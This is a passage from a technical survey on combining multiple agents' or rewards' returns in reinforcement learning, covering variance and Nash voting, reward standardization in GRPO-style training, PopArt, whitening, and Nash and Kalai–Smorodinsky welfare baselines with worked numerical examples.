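Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance voting with Nash voting, which is unrelated to Nash welfare. Nash voting gives each theory the same budget for a whole episode. At each step, a theory can cast votes of any size for or against each action, and these votes use up part of its budget. The theories learn how to vote by trial and error. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total.

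In the tests, a trolley is about to hit m people. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent actively causes. The table shows how the two theories rate each option.

| Environment | Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert the trolley toward one person | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing | −m | 0 |
| Double | Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
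| Double | Divert the trolley toward two people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | −m | 0 |
| Doomsday | The two classic options, or a disaster | −300 for the disaster | −10 for the disaster |

In the classic environment, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the track. Each theory had only one decision to make, so it used all its votes on its favorite option, even if it preferred that option only slightly. When an episode contained two dilemmas and the theories didn't know the stakes of the second, they sometimes saved votes, and the stakes began to affect the outcome. Variance voting responded to the stakes in both cases. How sensitive a rule should be to stakes is disputable. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) points out that less sensitivity to stakes goes with more sensitivity to credence, and that too much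 attention to stakes lets an improbable theory dominate.

In the double environment, diverting the trolley toward two people is a reasonable compromise. Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor glitches, because the theory with more credence could always secure its preferred outcome. It sometimes chose the compromise when the theories had trained without knowing which opponent they would face. Variance voting chose the compromise when the two credences were similar, and did so more often as m increased. These results are qualitative, since each version had only one training run and Nash voting was often unstable.

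The doomsday environment shows the weakness of variance voting. Both theories rate the disaster worst, but adding it to the options made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. In a single decision with m = 10 and no disaster option, each theory's two ratings are 2 standard deviations apart, so the theory with more credence wins. Adding the disaster raises the standard deviations to about 139 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology. Utilitarianism's preference for diverting the trolley shrinks to 9/139 = 0.06 standard deviations, while deontology's preference for doing nothing shrinks only to 1/4.5 = 0.22. The agent then does nothing unless its credence in utilitarianism exceeds about 77%.

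The disaster has the same effect as W. Ecoffet and Lehman considered removing options that every theory rejects, but a third theory that favored the disaster would restore it as an option, even if that theory had very little credence. Nash voting made the same choices with and without the disaster.

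## Normalization during training and when it changes the collective objective

Most training programs standardize returns by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. They do this to keep learning updates at a workable size, not to give every agent equal weight. If each agent learns only from its own return, standardizing changes how fast the agents learn. If the program standardizes the agents' returns and then adds them into one objective, it can change which joint policy the group learns.

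### When each agent maximizes its own return

An agent's policy has adjustable parameters, which determine the probability p(τ) of each possible episode τ. If the episode's return is G(τ), the expected return is J = Σ p(τ)G(τ). Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so the gradient of J, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

∇J = Σ G(τ)∇p(τ) = Σ p(τ) × G(τ) × ∇p(τ)/p(τ) = average of G∇log p

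The agent can estimate this average from sampled episodes and make those with high returns more likely. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) trace the method to Ronald Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm.

If the program uses (G − μ)/σ, often called the advantage, in place of G, the agent's objective stays the same. Subtracting μ makes no difference on average, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the average of ∇log p is therefore zero. Dividing by σ changes the average update from ∇J to ∇J/σ, which points in the same direction but can be longer or shorter. If B's designer multiplies B's rewards by 10, σ also grows tenfold, and B learns exactly as it would have without the change.

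Step sizes can still matter when several agents learn at once. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) points out that agents starting from the same position may reach a different equilibrium if their relative learning rates change. Standardization can therefore change the outcome of a game without changing any agent's goals. The optimizer may already remove much of the difference in scale. The widely used optimizer Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. In the Atari experiments of *Return-based Scaling* (2021), Adam seemed to cancel much of the difference in scale between games when the agent had a single value output.

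The argument also holds only if σ stays constant throughout an agent's experience. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, σ varies between questions. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO standardizes each answer's reward using the mean and standard deviation of that group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained this way to predict the probabilities of random events became extremely overconfident, and that removing the division by σ restored their calibration.

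For example, suppose an event occurs 90% of the time, the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, and the model tries forecasts of 89% and 91%. If the event occurs, the higher forecast scores better by 0.022. If it doesn't, the higher forecast scores worse by 0.20, nine times as much. The event occurs nine times as often as not, so the two effects balance. Dividing by each group's σ makes the two differences equal in size, so the more frequent outcome has more influence and the forecasts move toward certainty.

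### When one objective adds the agents' returns

Now let a single program control the whole group and add up the agents' standardized returns. The average update is

average of Σᵢ ((Gᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)∇log p = Σᵢ ∇Jᵢ/σᵢ

If the σᵢ are constants, this is the gradient of Σ Jᵢ/σᵢ. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a model trained on several rewards. The program then maximizes a variance-normalized sum instead of the plain sum.

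Adding the returns first and then standardizing the total avoids this. The update is then ∇(ΣJᵢ) divided by one common number, and the best policy has the largest unweighted sum of returns. The table gives the standardized scores when the program samples X, Y and Z equally often.

| Joint policy | Add, then standardize | Same, with B's rewards × 10 | Standardize, then add (with either scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
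| X | **0.89** | −1.40 | −0.24 |
| Y | 0.51 | 0.55 | **0.55** |
| Z | −1.40 | **0.85** | −0.32 |

Adding before standardizing makes the result depend on B's units, while standardizing before adding discards any information that the original units contained. To keep that information, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) divides all the components of a robot's reward by the standard deviation of their sum. Standardizing each component separately would erase their relative sizes.

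Subtracting a separate mean for each agent is harmless in both cases. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to play both sides of games such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified poker. Moving first may be an advantage, so they subtracted each role's average return but didn't divide by its standard deviation. Because both roles share the same parameters, dividing would have changed how much an improvement in one role counted relative to an improvement in the other.

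### Why the weights drift

The σᵢ change as the program learns, because they measure the spread of returns under its current policy. For example, suppose the program can choose X, Y, Z or W, the policy with returns of (−20, 3). While it chooses all four equally often, the updates favor Z over Y. Once W's share drops below about 14%, with the others sharing the rest equally, the updates favor Y over Z, because learning to avoid W has also reduced B's weight.

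If the policy has narrowed to two options and the agents disagree about them, learning can stop. Suppose the policy chooses X with probability p and Y otherwise. Moving from X to Y lowers A's return by 4 and raises B's by 3. The standard deviations of their returns are 4√(p(1−p)) for A and 3√(p(1−p)) for B, so after standardization the loss and the gain are both 1/√(p(1−p)) and cancel exactly. The average update is therefore zero for every p, and the policy stays where it is, even though X has the higher plain sum, 10 to 9.

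One might hope that the drifting weights still add up to some fixed welfare function, only a more complicated one than a weighted sum. In general they don't. Consider two ways of choosing among the four joint policies at random:

- A coin toss between X and Z gives expected returns of 5 for A and 2 for B. The standard deviations are also 5 and 2, so one unit of B's return counts as 2.5 units of A's.
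- Choosing X 37% of the time, Y 45%, Z 11% and W 7% gives the same expected returns, but the standard deviations are 7.50 and 1.56. One unit of B's return now counts as 4.8 units of A's.

A small change that lowers A's expected return by three times as much as it raises B's will decrease the standardized sum in one case and increase it in the other. The expected returns are identical in the two cases, so no welfare function of expected returns can agree with both results. Ecoffet and Lehman give a more dramatic example, in which the policy under variance voting cycles and never settles. A learner that steadily climbed a fixed function could not cycle.

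Rewards that only record success or failure are an exception. If an agent succeeds with probability J, its standard deviation is √(J(1−J)), so the weight depends only on the expected return. Davis and Recht show that GRPO, with many samples per question, then follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √J, whose derivative is 1/√(J(1−J)). Because this function increases with J, maximizing it for a single question is equivalent to maximizing J, but with several questions it changes how much progress on one counts relative to progress on another. Davis and Recht find the practical effects hard to predict and see no reason to prefer this function to J.

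The same calculation applies to several agents that each succeed or fail. Standardizing before adding would maximize

W = 2 arcsin √J₁ + … + 2 arcsin √Jₙ

This is a strange measure of welfare because it favors equality among agents that mostly fail and inequality among agents that mostly succeed. It ranks success rates of 10% and 10% above 0% and 20%, by 1.29 to 0.93, but it ranks 100% and 80% above 90% and 90%, by 5.36 to 5.00. Davis and Recht note that the choice of function wouldn't matter if a flexible enough model could answer every question correctly. It would still matter for agents with conflicting interests, because they can't all succeed.

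### Frozen statistics and PopArt

One way to stop the drift is to calculate the statistics once, before training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, do this for a medical question-answering model with many rewards, some yes-or-no and others continuous. They have the starting model answer a large set of questions, calculate the mean and standard deviation of each reward over those answers, and use these values throughout training. They argue that running statistics fluctuate early in training, which destabilizes the objective and makes the updates oscillate.

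They also tried the opposite approach, continuously adjusting the weights so that every reward contributed equally to the total. Formatting was easy to learn, so its score rose and the method shifted weight from it to reasoning, which the model wasn't ready to improve. Formatting then deteriorated, its weight went back up, and the cycle repeated. The rule equalized average contributions, not variances, but it shows how weights that react to the policy can keep the policy from settling.

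*MedGRPO* (2025) also takes its statistics from the starting model, but uses the median and the spread of the middle half of the scores. For one medical video task, the median score was 0.5 on one dataset and 0.12 on another. A logistic function maps both medians to the same reward.

For agents, frozen statistics would give a definite welfare function, Σ Jᵢ/σᵢ with the σᵢ measured at the start, as long as nothing clips the returns or transforms them nonlinearly afterwards. But the weights would then depend on the starting policy. If it picked X, Y, Z and W equally often, Z would remain the best policy long after the agents had stopped choosing W. If it already avoided W, Y would be best. An agent that rarely earned anything at first could dominate the sum. Suppose one agent initially gets an apple in one episode in 100 and none in the rest, while another gets 0 or 10 apples with equal probability.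 Their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 5, so each apple that the first agent later learns to collect counts as much as 50 of the other's.

PopArt, an older tool, rescales the returns a value network learns to predict without changing the agent's objective. Many learners train such a network, and large returns cause large errors and erratic updates. The usual remedy for Atari games was to clip every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that clipping makes the agent maximize how often it scores instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, clipping reduces the reward for eating a ghost from as much as 1,600 points to 1.

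With PopArt, the network predicts a standardized value n, which converts to ordinary units as σn + μ. When μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that the converted prediction stays the same. For example, with σ = 2 and μ = 10, a standardized value of 1.5 corresponds to a return of 13. If σ becomes 4 and μ becomes 5, the adjustment changes the standardized value to 2, which still converts to 13.

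Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single network on 57 Atari games, with a separate μ and σ for each game. They standardized the policy updates as well as the predictions, so this is an example of standardizing before adding. With unclipped rewards, the median score was 107% of a human player's, compared with 0.3% without PopArt. They also argue against fixing the statistics in advance, because returns grow by an unpredictable amount as the agent improves.

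The goals of playing different games well don't conflict, however. The screen usually shows which game is running, so a network can get better at Pong without getting worse at Ms. Pac-Man, except that both games use some of its capacity. Drifting weights then mostly affect which game the network learns first.

Much the same is true of *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026), the closest study of people with different tastes. The method sorts users into groups and compares each reward with the running mean and standard deviation for the user's group. If one group's rewards average 0.8 and another's 0.3, a response that scores 0.3 with a user from the second group counts as average instead of poor. A model trained this way predicted which of four films a user would watch next with 65.8% accuracy, compared with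 63.8% for GRPO. But each prediction is for one user, whose profile the model is given, so the users, unlike A and B, never have to share an outcome.

### Per-agent normalization with one shared reward

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) standardizes rewards separately for each agent in a team of language models. In the paper's search task, a verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it and an answer agent writes the reply. The whole team receives one reward, R, for the final result.

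Although the reward is shared, its average can differ between agents because they aren't all active equally often. A search agent that the verifier calls mainly for hard questions takes part in more failures. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation over all the runs in a group, and μₖ and σₖ those over the steps in which agent k acts. With GRPO's usual standardization, the average squared advantage for agent k is

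(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ²

The average squared size of the agent's gradient is proportional to this factor, apart from a correction that is usually small. Suppose nine of ten runs succeed, and the search agent acts once in the failed run and once in a successful one. Then μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.3, while μₖ and σₖ are both 0.5, so the factor is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09 ≈ 4.6. Replacing μ and σ with μₖ and σₖ makes the factor exactly 1. In training, this change largely eliminated the sudden jumps in gradient size seen with GRPO.

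Feng and colleagues compared per-agent statistics with GRPO, measuring accuracy averaged over 16 attempts per question. Across four combinations of model and setup in each task, per-agent statistics gave relative gains of 5.6% in mathematics (about 3.2 percentage points) and 15.2% in search (about 5.3 points). Most of the gain in search came from one combination, in which the team trained with GRPO learned never to call the search agent and scored 28.0, against 43.8 with per-agent statistics. In that combination, separate means alone raised the score to 39.1, and separate standard deviations alone raised it to 42.9. The other three search gains were between 1.1 and 2.4 points.

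None of this compares one agent's interests with another's. If every agent has the same expected return J, then Σ J/σₖ is a positive multiple of J, and every choice of σₖ leads to the same best joint policy. The study is good evidence that per-agent statistics can stabilize learning, but it can't show whether they settle conflicts between agents fairly. *s³* (2026), another method for training teams with a shared reward, standardizes once per team rather than per agent, because treating members as separate samples would count one result many times and compare teammates with the same reward.

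### Several rewards for one model

Training one language model on several rewards comes closer to the problem of A and B, because a single response can score well on one reward and badly on another. The standard approach adds the rewards and applies GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead standardizes each reward within the group of responses before adding them.

The GDPO paper's main argument uses an example with two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. When the responses' totals differ, they are (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2), and GRPO standardizes all three pairs to (−0.71, 0.71). When the totals are equal, both advantages are zero. GRPO therefore distinguishes only two cases, and a response that earns both rewards gets no more credit than one that earns a single reward. GDPO distinguishes three, because it turns (0, 1) into (−0.71, 0.71) but (0, 2) into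 (−1.41, 1.41).

GDPO makes the extra distinction when the rewards agree, but it can lose information when they conflict. If one response earns only the first reward and the other only the second, the standardized rewards cancel and both advantages are zero. With equal weights, the same happens for three responses whose rewards are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because the two rewards are exact opposites, although Liu and colleagues state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this example. For two responses that follow X and Y, GDPO would give A's and B's interests equal and opposite advantages, whatever the size of their gains.

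GDPO did better than GRPO at tool calling, mathematics and programming. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was up to 6.3% higher for one model and 2.3% higher for another. Dropping the division by σ from GRPO would also separate (0, 1) from (0, 2), but in the tool-calling test a model trained that way never learned the required format. Liu and colleagues also warn that if one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrates on the easier one whatever weight the designer chooses. They suggest granting the easy reward only when the model has reached a threshold on the hard one. Between agents, such a rule would let one agent benefit only after another had done well enough, so adopting it would mean deciding which agent has priority.

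*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing et al., 2026) leaves the sum of rewards alone and changes only the divisor, which is normally the sum's standard deviation. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances, so a reward with a large scale can dominate the divisor. In a constructed example with four responses and three rewards, the third reward's variance is 14.17 out of a total of 15.55, or 91%, although the first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated and the third is nearly unrelated to either. *CorrGRPO* replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale. In the example, this reduces the divisor from 3.94 to 2.32 and increases every advantage by the same factor of 1.7.

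CorrGRPO therefore ranks the responses to each question exactly as the plain sum does. The large reward still dominates the ranking, but the amount each question contributes to learning changes. Applied to A and B, the method would still favor Z after someone multiplied B's rewards by 10. On four programming benchmarks, its average score was between 0.8 and 4.2 points higher than GRPO's, depending on model size, and it beat GDPO at every size. The designers had chosen the weights of the seven rewards themselves, so there was good reason to preserve them.

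### Correlated rewards and agents with overlapping interests

Equal standard deviations don't guarantee equal influence if some of the rewards move together. Olaleye and colleagues calculate how closely a weighted sum of standardized rewards follows each one. With weights wⱼ and correlations ρⱼₖ, the covariance between the sum and reward k is

wₖ + Σ wⱼρⱼₖ

where the second term runs over the other rewards. Suppose three rewards have weights of 1, the first two are perfectly correlated and the third is independent. The covariances are then 2, 2 and 1. In the tool-calling experiments, the overlap between rewards would account for 34% of the variance of such a sum with two rewards and 57% with four.

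This means that agents with similar returns reinforce each other. Suppose a third agent, C, has the same returns as A from X, Y and Z. Each agent's returns still have a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling, but the totals for X, Y and Z change from 2.43, 3.22 and 2.35 to 4.87, 4.69 and 2.35, so X replaces Y as the highest. This is reasonable if C acts for another person who wants what A's owner wants, since two people now favor X. But C could also be a second copy of A run by the same owner. Standardization stops owners from gaining influence by writing larger rewards, but they can still gain it by adding agents.

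Olaleye and colleagues remove the overlap by whitening, a transformation that turns the standardized rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. The designer's weights then apply to these components. If A's and C's rewards were almost perfectly correlated with each other and uncorrelated with everyone else's, whitening would give them a combined weight of about 1.4 instead of 2.

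However, whitening can give some of the original rewards negative weights. With two rewards and weights a > b, this happens to the second reward whenever the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). In a mathematics experiment, the weights were 1 for correctness and 0.3 for formatting, so the threshold was 0.55. The actual correlation was about 0.98, and whitening changed the weights to 2.94 and −2.01. As a result, the model learned to format its answers badly, and its formatting score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

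Equal weights prevent such a reversal between two agents but not among three. Suppose agent A's returns have a correlation of 0.7 with B's and with C's, while B's and C's returns are uncorrelated. Starting from weights of 1, whitening gives A a weight of about −1.2 and B and C weights of about 2.1 each. A policy that harmed A and left B and C unaffected would then increase the collective objective, which violates the Pareto condition. The reversal occurs at any correlation above 2/3. For agents that represent people, this seems a much worse fault than counting a shared interest twice.

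Whitening hasn't shown a clear practical benefit either. With three rewards, it achieved a 3.8% higher training reward than GDPO but slightly lower accuracy on new problems. Olaleye and colleagues also say that whether correlated rewards need correction depends on what the weights mean. If the weights apply to the original rewards, no correction is needed.

The algebra is the same for agents as for rewards, but the experimental results carry over much less well. None of these studies took agents with separate, conflicting returns and compared training on the sum of their standardized returns with training on raw returns or with frozen statistics. Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting comes closest, but its parties were moral theories inside one agent. The version of Clean Up in which two agents get 2 per apple would be a natural test, since standardization should remove the effect of the doubled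 rewards if all else is equal.

Such a test would also need a way to judge the outcome. Researchers who train one model on several rewards can check its accuracy on new problems, and they have a reason to normalize if doing so raises accuracy. There is no comparable score for A and B. If normalization moves the group from X to Y, whether that is an improvement depends on the welfare function used to judge it.

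## Nash welfare, its independence from scale and its need for a zero point

Nash welfare is the product of the agents' gains over their baselines, and maximizing it does not require normalizing the scale of returns. The same policy maximizes it if an agent's returns are multiplied by 10, or divided by their range or standard deviation. However, the designer has to choose each agent's baseline, the return that counts as zero gain, and different baselines can lead to different policies.

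### Why the units cancel

Suppose agent i's returns change from Uᵢ to aUᵢ + b, with a > 0. If its baseline dᵢ is its return from some definite outcome, the baseline becomes adᵢ + b. The agent's new gain under policy π is

(aUᵢ(π) + b) − (adᵢ + b) = a(Uᵢ(π) − dᵢ)

The offset b cancels, and a multiplies every policy's product, so the same policy still has the largest product. The same argument lets each of the other agents have its own scale factor. If the baseline is a fixed number, such as zero, the argument still works for scale factors but not for offsets.

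Nash welfare still trades one agent's interests against another's, but in percentages. A 1% gain to A roughly offsets a 1% loss to B. At Y = (6, 3), with baselines of zero, 1% is 0.06 for A and 0.03 for B, so one unit of B's return is worth two of A's. If B's rewards are ten times larger, 1% is 0.3 for B, and one unit of B's return is worth only 0.2 of A's. Caradonna and Raines derived this percentage unit from a dilation about the worst outcome.

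When the agents can choose between policies at random, a policy maximizes Nash welfare if, for every alternative, the agents' percentage changes in gain add up to zero or less. Moving from Y to X would raise A's gain by 67% and lower B's by 100%. Moving from Y to Z would lower A's by 100% and raise B's by 33%. Both totals are negative, so Y has a higher product than any other mixture of the three policies.

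### Nash's bargaining axioms

The product comes from a theory of bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should each expect from an opportunity to cooperate, if they know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. Each possible agreement gives a pair of utilities. The two can also agree on a lottery, so any point on the line between two available pairs is available too. Nash assigned zero to the outcome without cooperation and left the scale of each person's utility arbitrary. A solution is a rule that picks one pair from every such set, and Nash required three things of it:

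- Efficiency: the rule never picks a pair if another available pair is better for both people.
- Symmetry: if the set stays the same when the two people trade places, both get the same utility.
- Independence: if the rule picks a pair from a large set, it also picks that pair from any smaller set that contains it.

Because the scales are arbitrary, rescaling a utility must not change the agreement either. Only maximizing the product meets all these conditions.

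A and B can illustrate the proof, assuming that both get 0 if they fail to agree. Dividing A's returns by 6 and B's by 3 turns Y into (1, 1), X into (1.67, 0) and Z into (0, 1.33). No pair or mixture of pairs now adds up to more than 2. Nash shows that this always happens when the pair with the highest product is rescaled to (1, 1), because some mixture of (1, 1) with a pair totaling more than 2 would have a product above 1. All these pairs therefore fit inside a larger symmetric set with no total above 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the rule must pick (1, 1) from the larger set. By independence, it must still pick (1, 1) after the added pairs are removed, and in the original units that is Y.

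Nash illustrates the rule with two people who barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades everything but the box for everything but the hat, so that Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Multiplying Jack's utilities by 10 would not change this deal, but the sum of utilities would then be highest if Bill gave Jack all five of his items and got back at most the pen.

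In this theory the situation determines the baseline, which is what happens without cooperation. Nash considered only cases in which neither person can affect the other without consent. Learning agents can often affect each other without consent, for example by eating all the apples in Harvest or by fining each other.

### A version for ranking policies

Bargaining theory is about people who could refuse a deal, but a welfare function has to rank policies even for agents that can't. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura adapted Nash's product to this purpose in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*. They assumed an origin, one of the worst states imaginable for everyone, and ranked options by the product of people's gains over that state.

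Their conditions resemble Arrow's but add anonymity and continuity. The main difference is in the independence condition, which lets the ranking of two options depend on how people value those two, the origin, and lotteries over the three, but not on how they value any other option. The ranking can therefore use the ratio of each person's gains from the two options. The origin also keeps gains from being negative.

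Reward functions have no natural lower limit of this kind, so the designer would have to invent an origin, like the imaginary outcome Low. Kaneko and Nakamura's conditions therefore justify using the product but do not determine the baseline.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule that also doesn't depend on scale. It picks the efficient agreement that gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain. For A and B, with a baseline of zero and largest gains of 10 and 4, the rule chooses Y about 87% of the time and X the rest. The expected returns are 6.52 and 2.61, each 65% of that agent's largest gain.

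Rachmilevitch (2014), in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, notes that among rules that are symmetric, weakly efficient and invariant to rescaling, only Nash's satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's is monotonic. Roughly, a monotonic rule never makes an agent worse off when the agreements available to it improve and the other agent's best possible gain stays the same.

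Nash's rule can lower an agent's return when an option improves for that agent. Suppose X improves from (10, 0) to (10, 2), which helps B and leaves A's return unchanged. X's product is now 20, more than Y's 18. If the agents can't mix policies, the group switches to X, and B's return falls from 3 to 2. If they can, B's return falls to 2.25 under Nash's rule but rises from 2.61 to 2.77 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

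The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is monotonic, but options nobody would choose can affect its result. With the original X, suppose someone rules out all agreements that give A more than 8. The mixture that the rule picked is still available, but A's largest gain is now 8 instead of 10, so the rule moves to Y. Nash's rule picks Y in both cases. Both rules need a baseline because they work with gains.

### What an offset does

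With baselines of zero, the products for X, Y and Z are 0, 18 and 0. Now suppose that B receives 10 more under every policy, perhaps from a bonus per step in episodes of fixed length. The returns become (10, 10), (6, 13) and (0, 14), and the products become 100, 78 and 0. X now wins, although B still ranks it last. B still loses 3 in moving from Y to X, but that is now 23% of its return instead of all of it, while A still gains 67%. Any total bonus above 4.5 makes X win.

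The bonus hurts B because it makes B look well off, so B's owner would do better to subtract a constant. Subtracting 3 makes Y appear worth nothing to B, and the mixture with the highest product is then a coin toss between Y and Z, which gives 3 to A and 3.5 to B in the original units. Owners can therefore gain by lowering rewards under Nash welfare with a fixed zero, whereas under a utilitarian sum they gain by multiplying them.

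A large offset that all agents share turns Nash welfare into the utilitarian sum. With two agents and an offset of c,

(U_A + c)(U_B + c) = c² + c(U_A + U_B) + U_A × U_B

The c² is the same for every policy, and when c is large the sum of returns outweighs the product of returns. Leaving out c², the scores for X, Y and Z are 10c, 9c + 18 and 4c, so X overtakes Y when c exceeds 18. With n agents, the logarithm of the product is

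n ln c + (U₁ + … + Uₙ)/c − (U₁² + … + Uₙ²)/(2c²) + …

The first term is again the same for every policy, and the term containing the sum shrinks more slowly than every later term. Every agent's return is then within a small percentage of c, so 1% of it is nearly the same number of units for every agent.

Adding a constant to the returns also makes the product sensitive to units, as the sum is. If the designer adds 100 to all returns, the products for X, Y and Z are 11,000, 10,918 and 10,400, and X wins. If someone multiplies B's rewards by 10 first, the products are 11,000, 13,780 and 14,000, and Z wins, which is the same reversal that the plain sum produced.

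### Which outcome should count as zero

A baseline taken from an actual outcome prevents accidental changes of this kind, because it shifts with the returns, but many outcomes could serve as the baseline. The table compares five baselines when W, the policy with returns of (−20, 3), is also available. Under all five baselines, X and W each leave at least one agent with no gain or a loss, so the table lists only the products for Y and Z.

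| Baseline | Baseline returns (A, B) | Y | Z | Returns from the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed bargaining, if both then get 0 | (0, 0) | **18** | 0 | (6, 3) |
| Failed bargaining, if B then carries out W | (−20, 3) | 0 | **20** | (0, 4) |
| Each agent's worst policy | (−20, 0) | 78 | **80** | (2, 3.67) |
| Picking one of the four policies at random | (−1, 2.5) | **3.5** | 1.5 | (4, 3.33) |
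| Agents trained selfishly, if they end up with 2 and 1 | (2, 1) | **8** | A loses | (6, 3) |

Failed bargaining is the natural baseline when agents have different owners who could withdraw. However, if one agent can harm another after negotiations fail, it can gain by threatening to do so, as the second row shows. B gets 3 from both W and Y, so it loses nothing by making the threat, which secures its favorite policy. For a company's own robots, which can't walk away from the company, failed bargaining may not correspond to any real outcome.

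The worst-policy baseline doesn't require a model of negotiation, but like range normalization, it lets the presence of W change which policy wins. Without W, each agent's worst return is 0, and Y wins. With W, A's gains from Y and Z are 26 and 20, a smaller relative difference, and Z wins with a product of 80 to Y's 78. Z wins whenever A's worst return is below −18, compared with −14 under range normalization.

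If the agents can mix policies, W's influence is more gradual. Choosing Z with probability s and Y otherwise gives a product of

(26 − 6s)(3 + s) = 78 + 8s − 6s²

which is highest at s = 2/3. The group then follows Y one-third of the time and Z two-thirds, with a product of 80.67. Mixtures start to include Z once A's worst return falls below −12, and they exclude Y once it reaches −24.

A baseline of the agents' returns from a random policy is easy to estimate, and in Clean Up it would be close to zero. But like variance normalization, it depends on how the designer counts policies or actions. If the environment has many ways to do damage, a random policy can also be almost as extreme a baseline as the worst policy.

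One way to train agents alone is to have them learn side by side, each from its own rewards. In Escape Room, such agents all get 0, which becomes their baseline. Taking turns at the lever then gives everyone a gain, while making the same three agents pull it every time leaves those three below the baseline. This baseline has some appeal when agents have separate owners, because every owner can see that cooperation beats what their agent would have achieved without it. However, an agent that learns to exploit the others gets a high baseline, and another training run may produce different baselines.

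The other possibility is to set each agent's baseline by training it alone in the environment. If one agent could pick 100 apples alone, and two could pick only 100 between them, each would have a baseline of 100, and no joint policy could give both a gain.

### Negative gains

A policy that makes two agents worse off than their baselines can have a positive product of gains. Suppose the baseline is (5, 2), the expected returns from a coin toss between X and Z. Y gives each agent a gain of 1, so its product is 1. A policy with returns of (1, 1) gives gains of −4 and −1, so its product is 4, although both agents do worse than under Y or the baseline.

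The usual solution is to exclude every policy that leaves an agent below its baseline. Taking logarithms enforces this, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined, but it also rules out gains of zero. Fan and colleagues therefore maximize the sum of ln(Rᵢ + λ), where Rᵢ is a user's total reward and λ is a small positive number. They consider only policies whose accumulated rewards are never negative.

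The offset λ makes the result depend on units again. With λ = 1, the products for X, Y and Z are 11, 28 and 5. If B's rewards are divided by 10, the products become 11, 9.1 and 1.4, and X wins instead of Y. With λ = 0.01, B's rewards would have to be more than 400 times smaller before X won. Designers should therefore keep λ small compared with every agent's typical gain. Mohamed and colleagues' practice of adding 1 to each return is safe only when returns are much larger than 1.

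### Averaging before or after taking logarithms

Computing welfare from expected returns rather than from individual episodes makes more difference for Nash welfare than for most welfare functions, because one agent's zero return makes the whole product zero. For example, a coin toss between X and Z has a product of 10 when computed from expected returns, but its average product over episodes is 0.

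Kim and colleagues recommend scoring each episode when a single run matters, and using expected returns when rewards build up over many runs. Fan and colleagues scored each episode because they did not want to call a policy fair if every run is unfair. They proved that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the highest average per-episode Nash welfare, even in a small, fully known environment without randomness. Dividing indivisible goods to maximize Nash welfare is already known to be hard, and such an environment can reproduce that problem by presenting the goods one by one and letting the agent choose who gets each. Maximizing the Nash welfare of expected returns, by contrast, is tractable in comparable environments.

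Scoring each episode also requires a policy with memory. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, one of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent then gives 1 to every user but one. If it remembers who was rewarded first and leaves that user out, everyone ends up with 1, and Nash welfare is 1. If it ignores the past, it leaves out the right user only one time in n. Otherwise somebody gets nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so the average is 1/n. Their algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, adds the rewards each user has received so far to an estimate of that user's future rewards, then takes the action whose totals give the highest welfare.

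Even for single episodes, averaging logarithms differs from averaging the geometric mean. Suppose one policy always gives both agents 4, while a second gives both agents 1 or both agents 9 with equal probability. Both agents have a higher expected return under the second policy.

| What the designer maximizes | Always (4, 4) | (1, 1) or (9, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the logarithms of expected returns | 2.77 | **3.22** |
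| Average sum of logarithms | **2.77** | 2.20 |
| Average geometric mean | 4 | **5** |

The average logarithm favors the safe policy because it penalizes risk, even though the agents agree on everything. Fan and colleagues define their goal with the geometric mean but use logarithms in the experiments because they are numerically more stable. Apart from the effect of λ, the two always rank single episodes the same way, but the example shows that they can rank policies differently.

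### How learning methods set the zero

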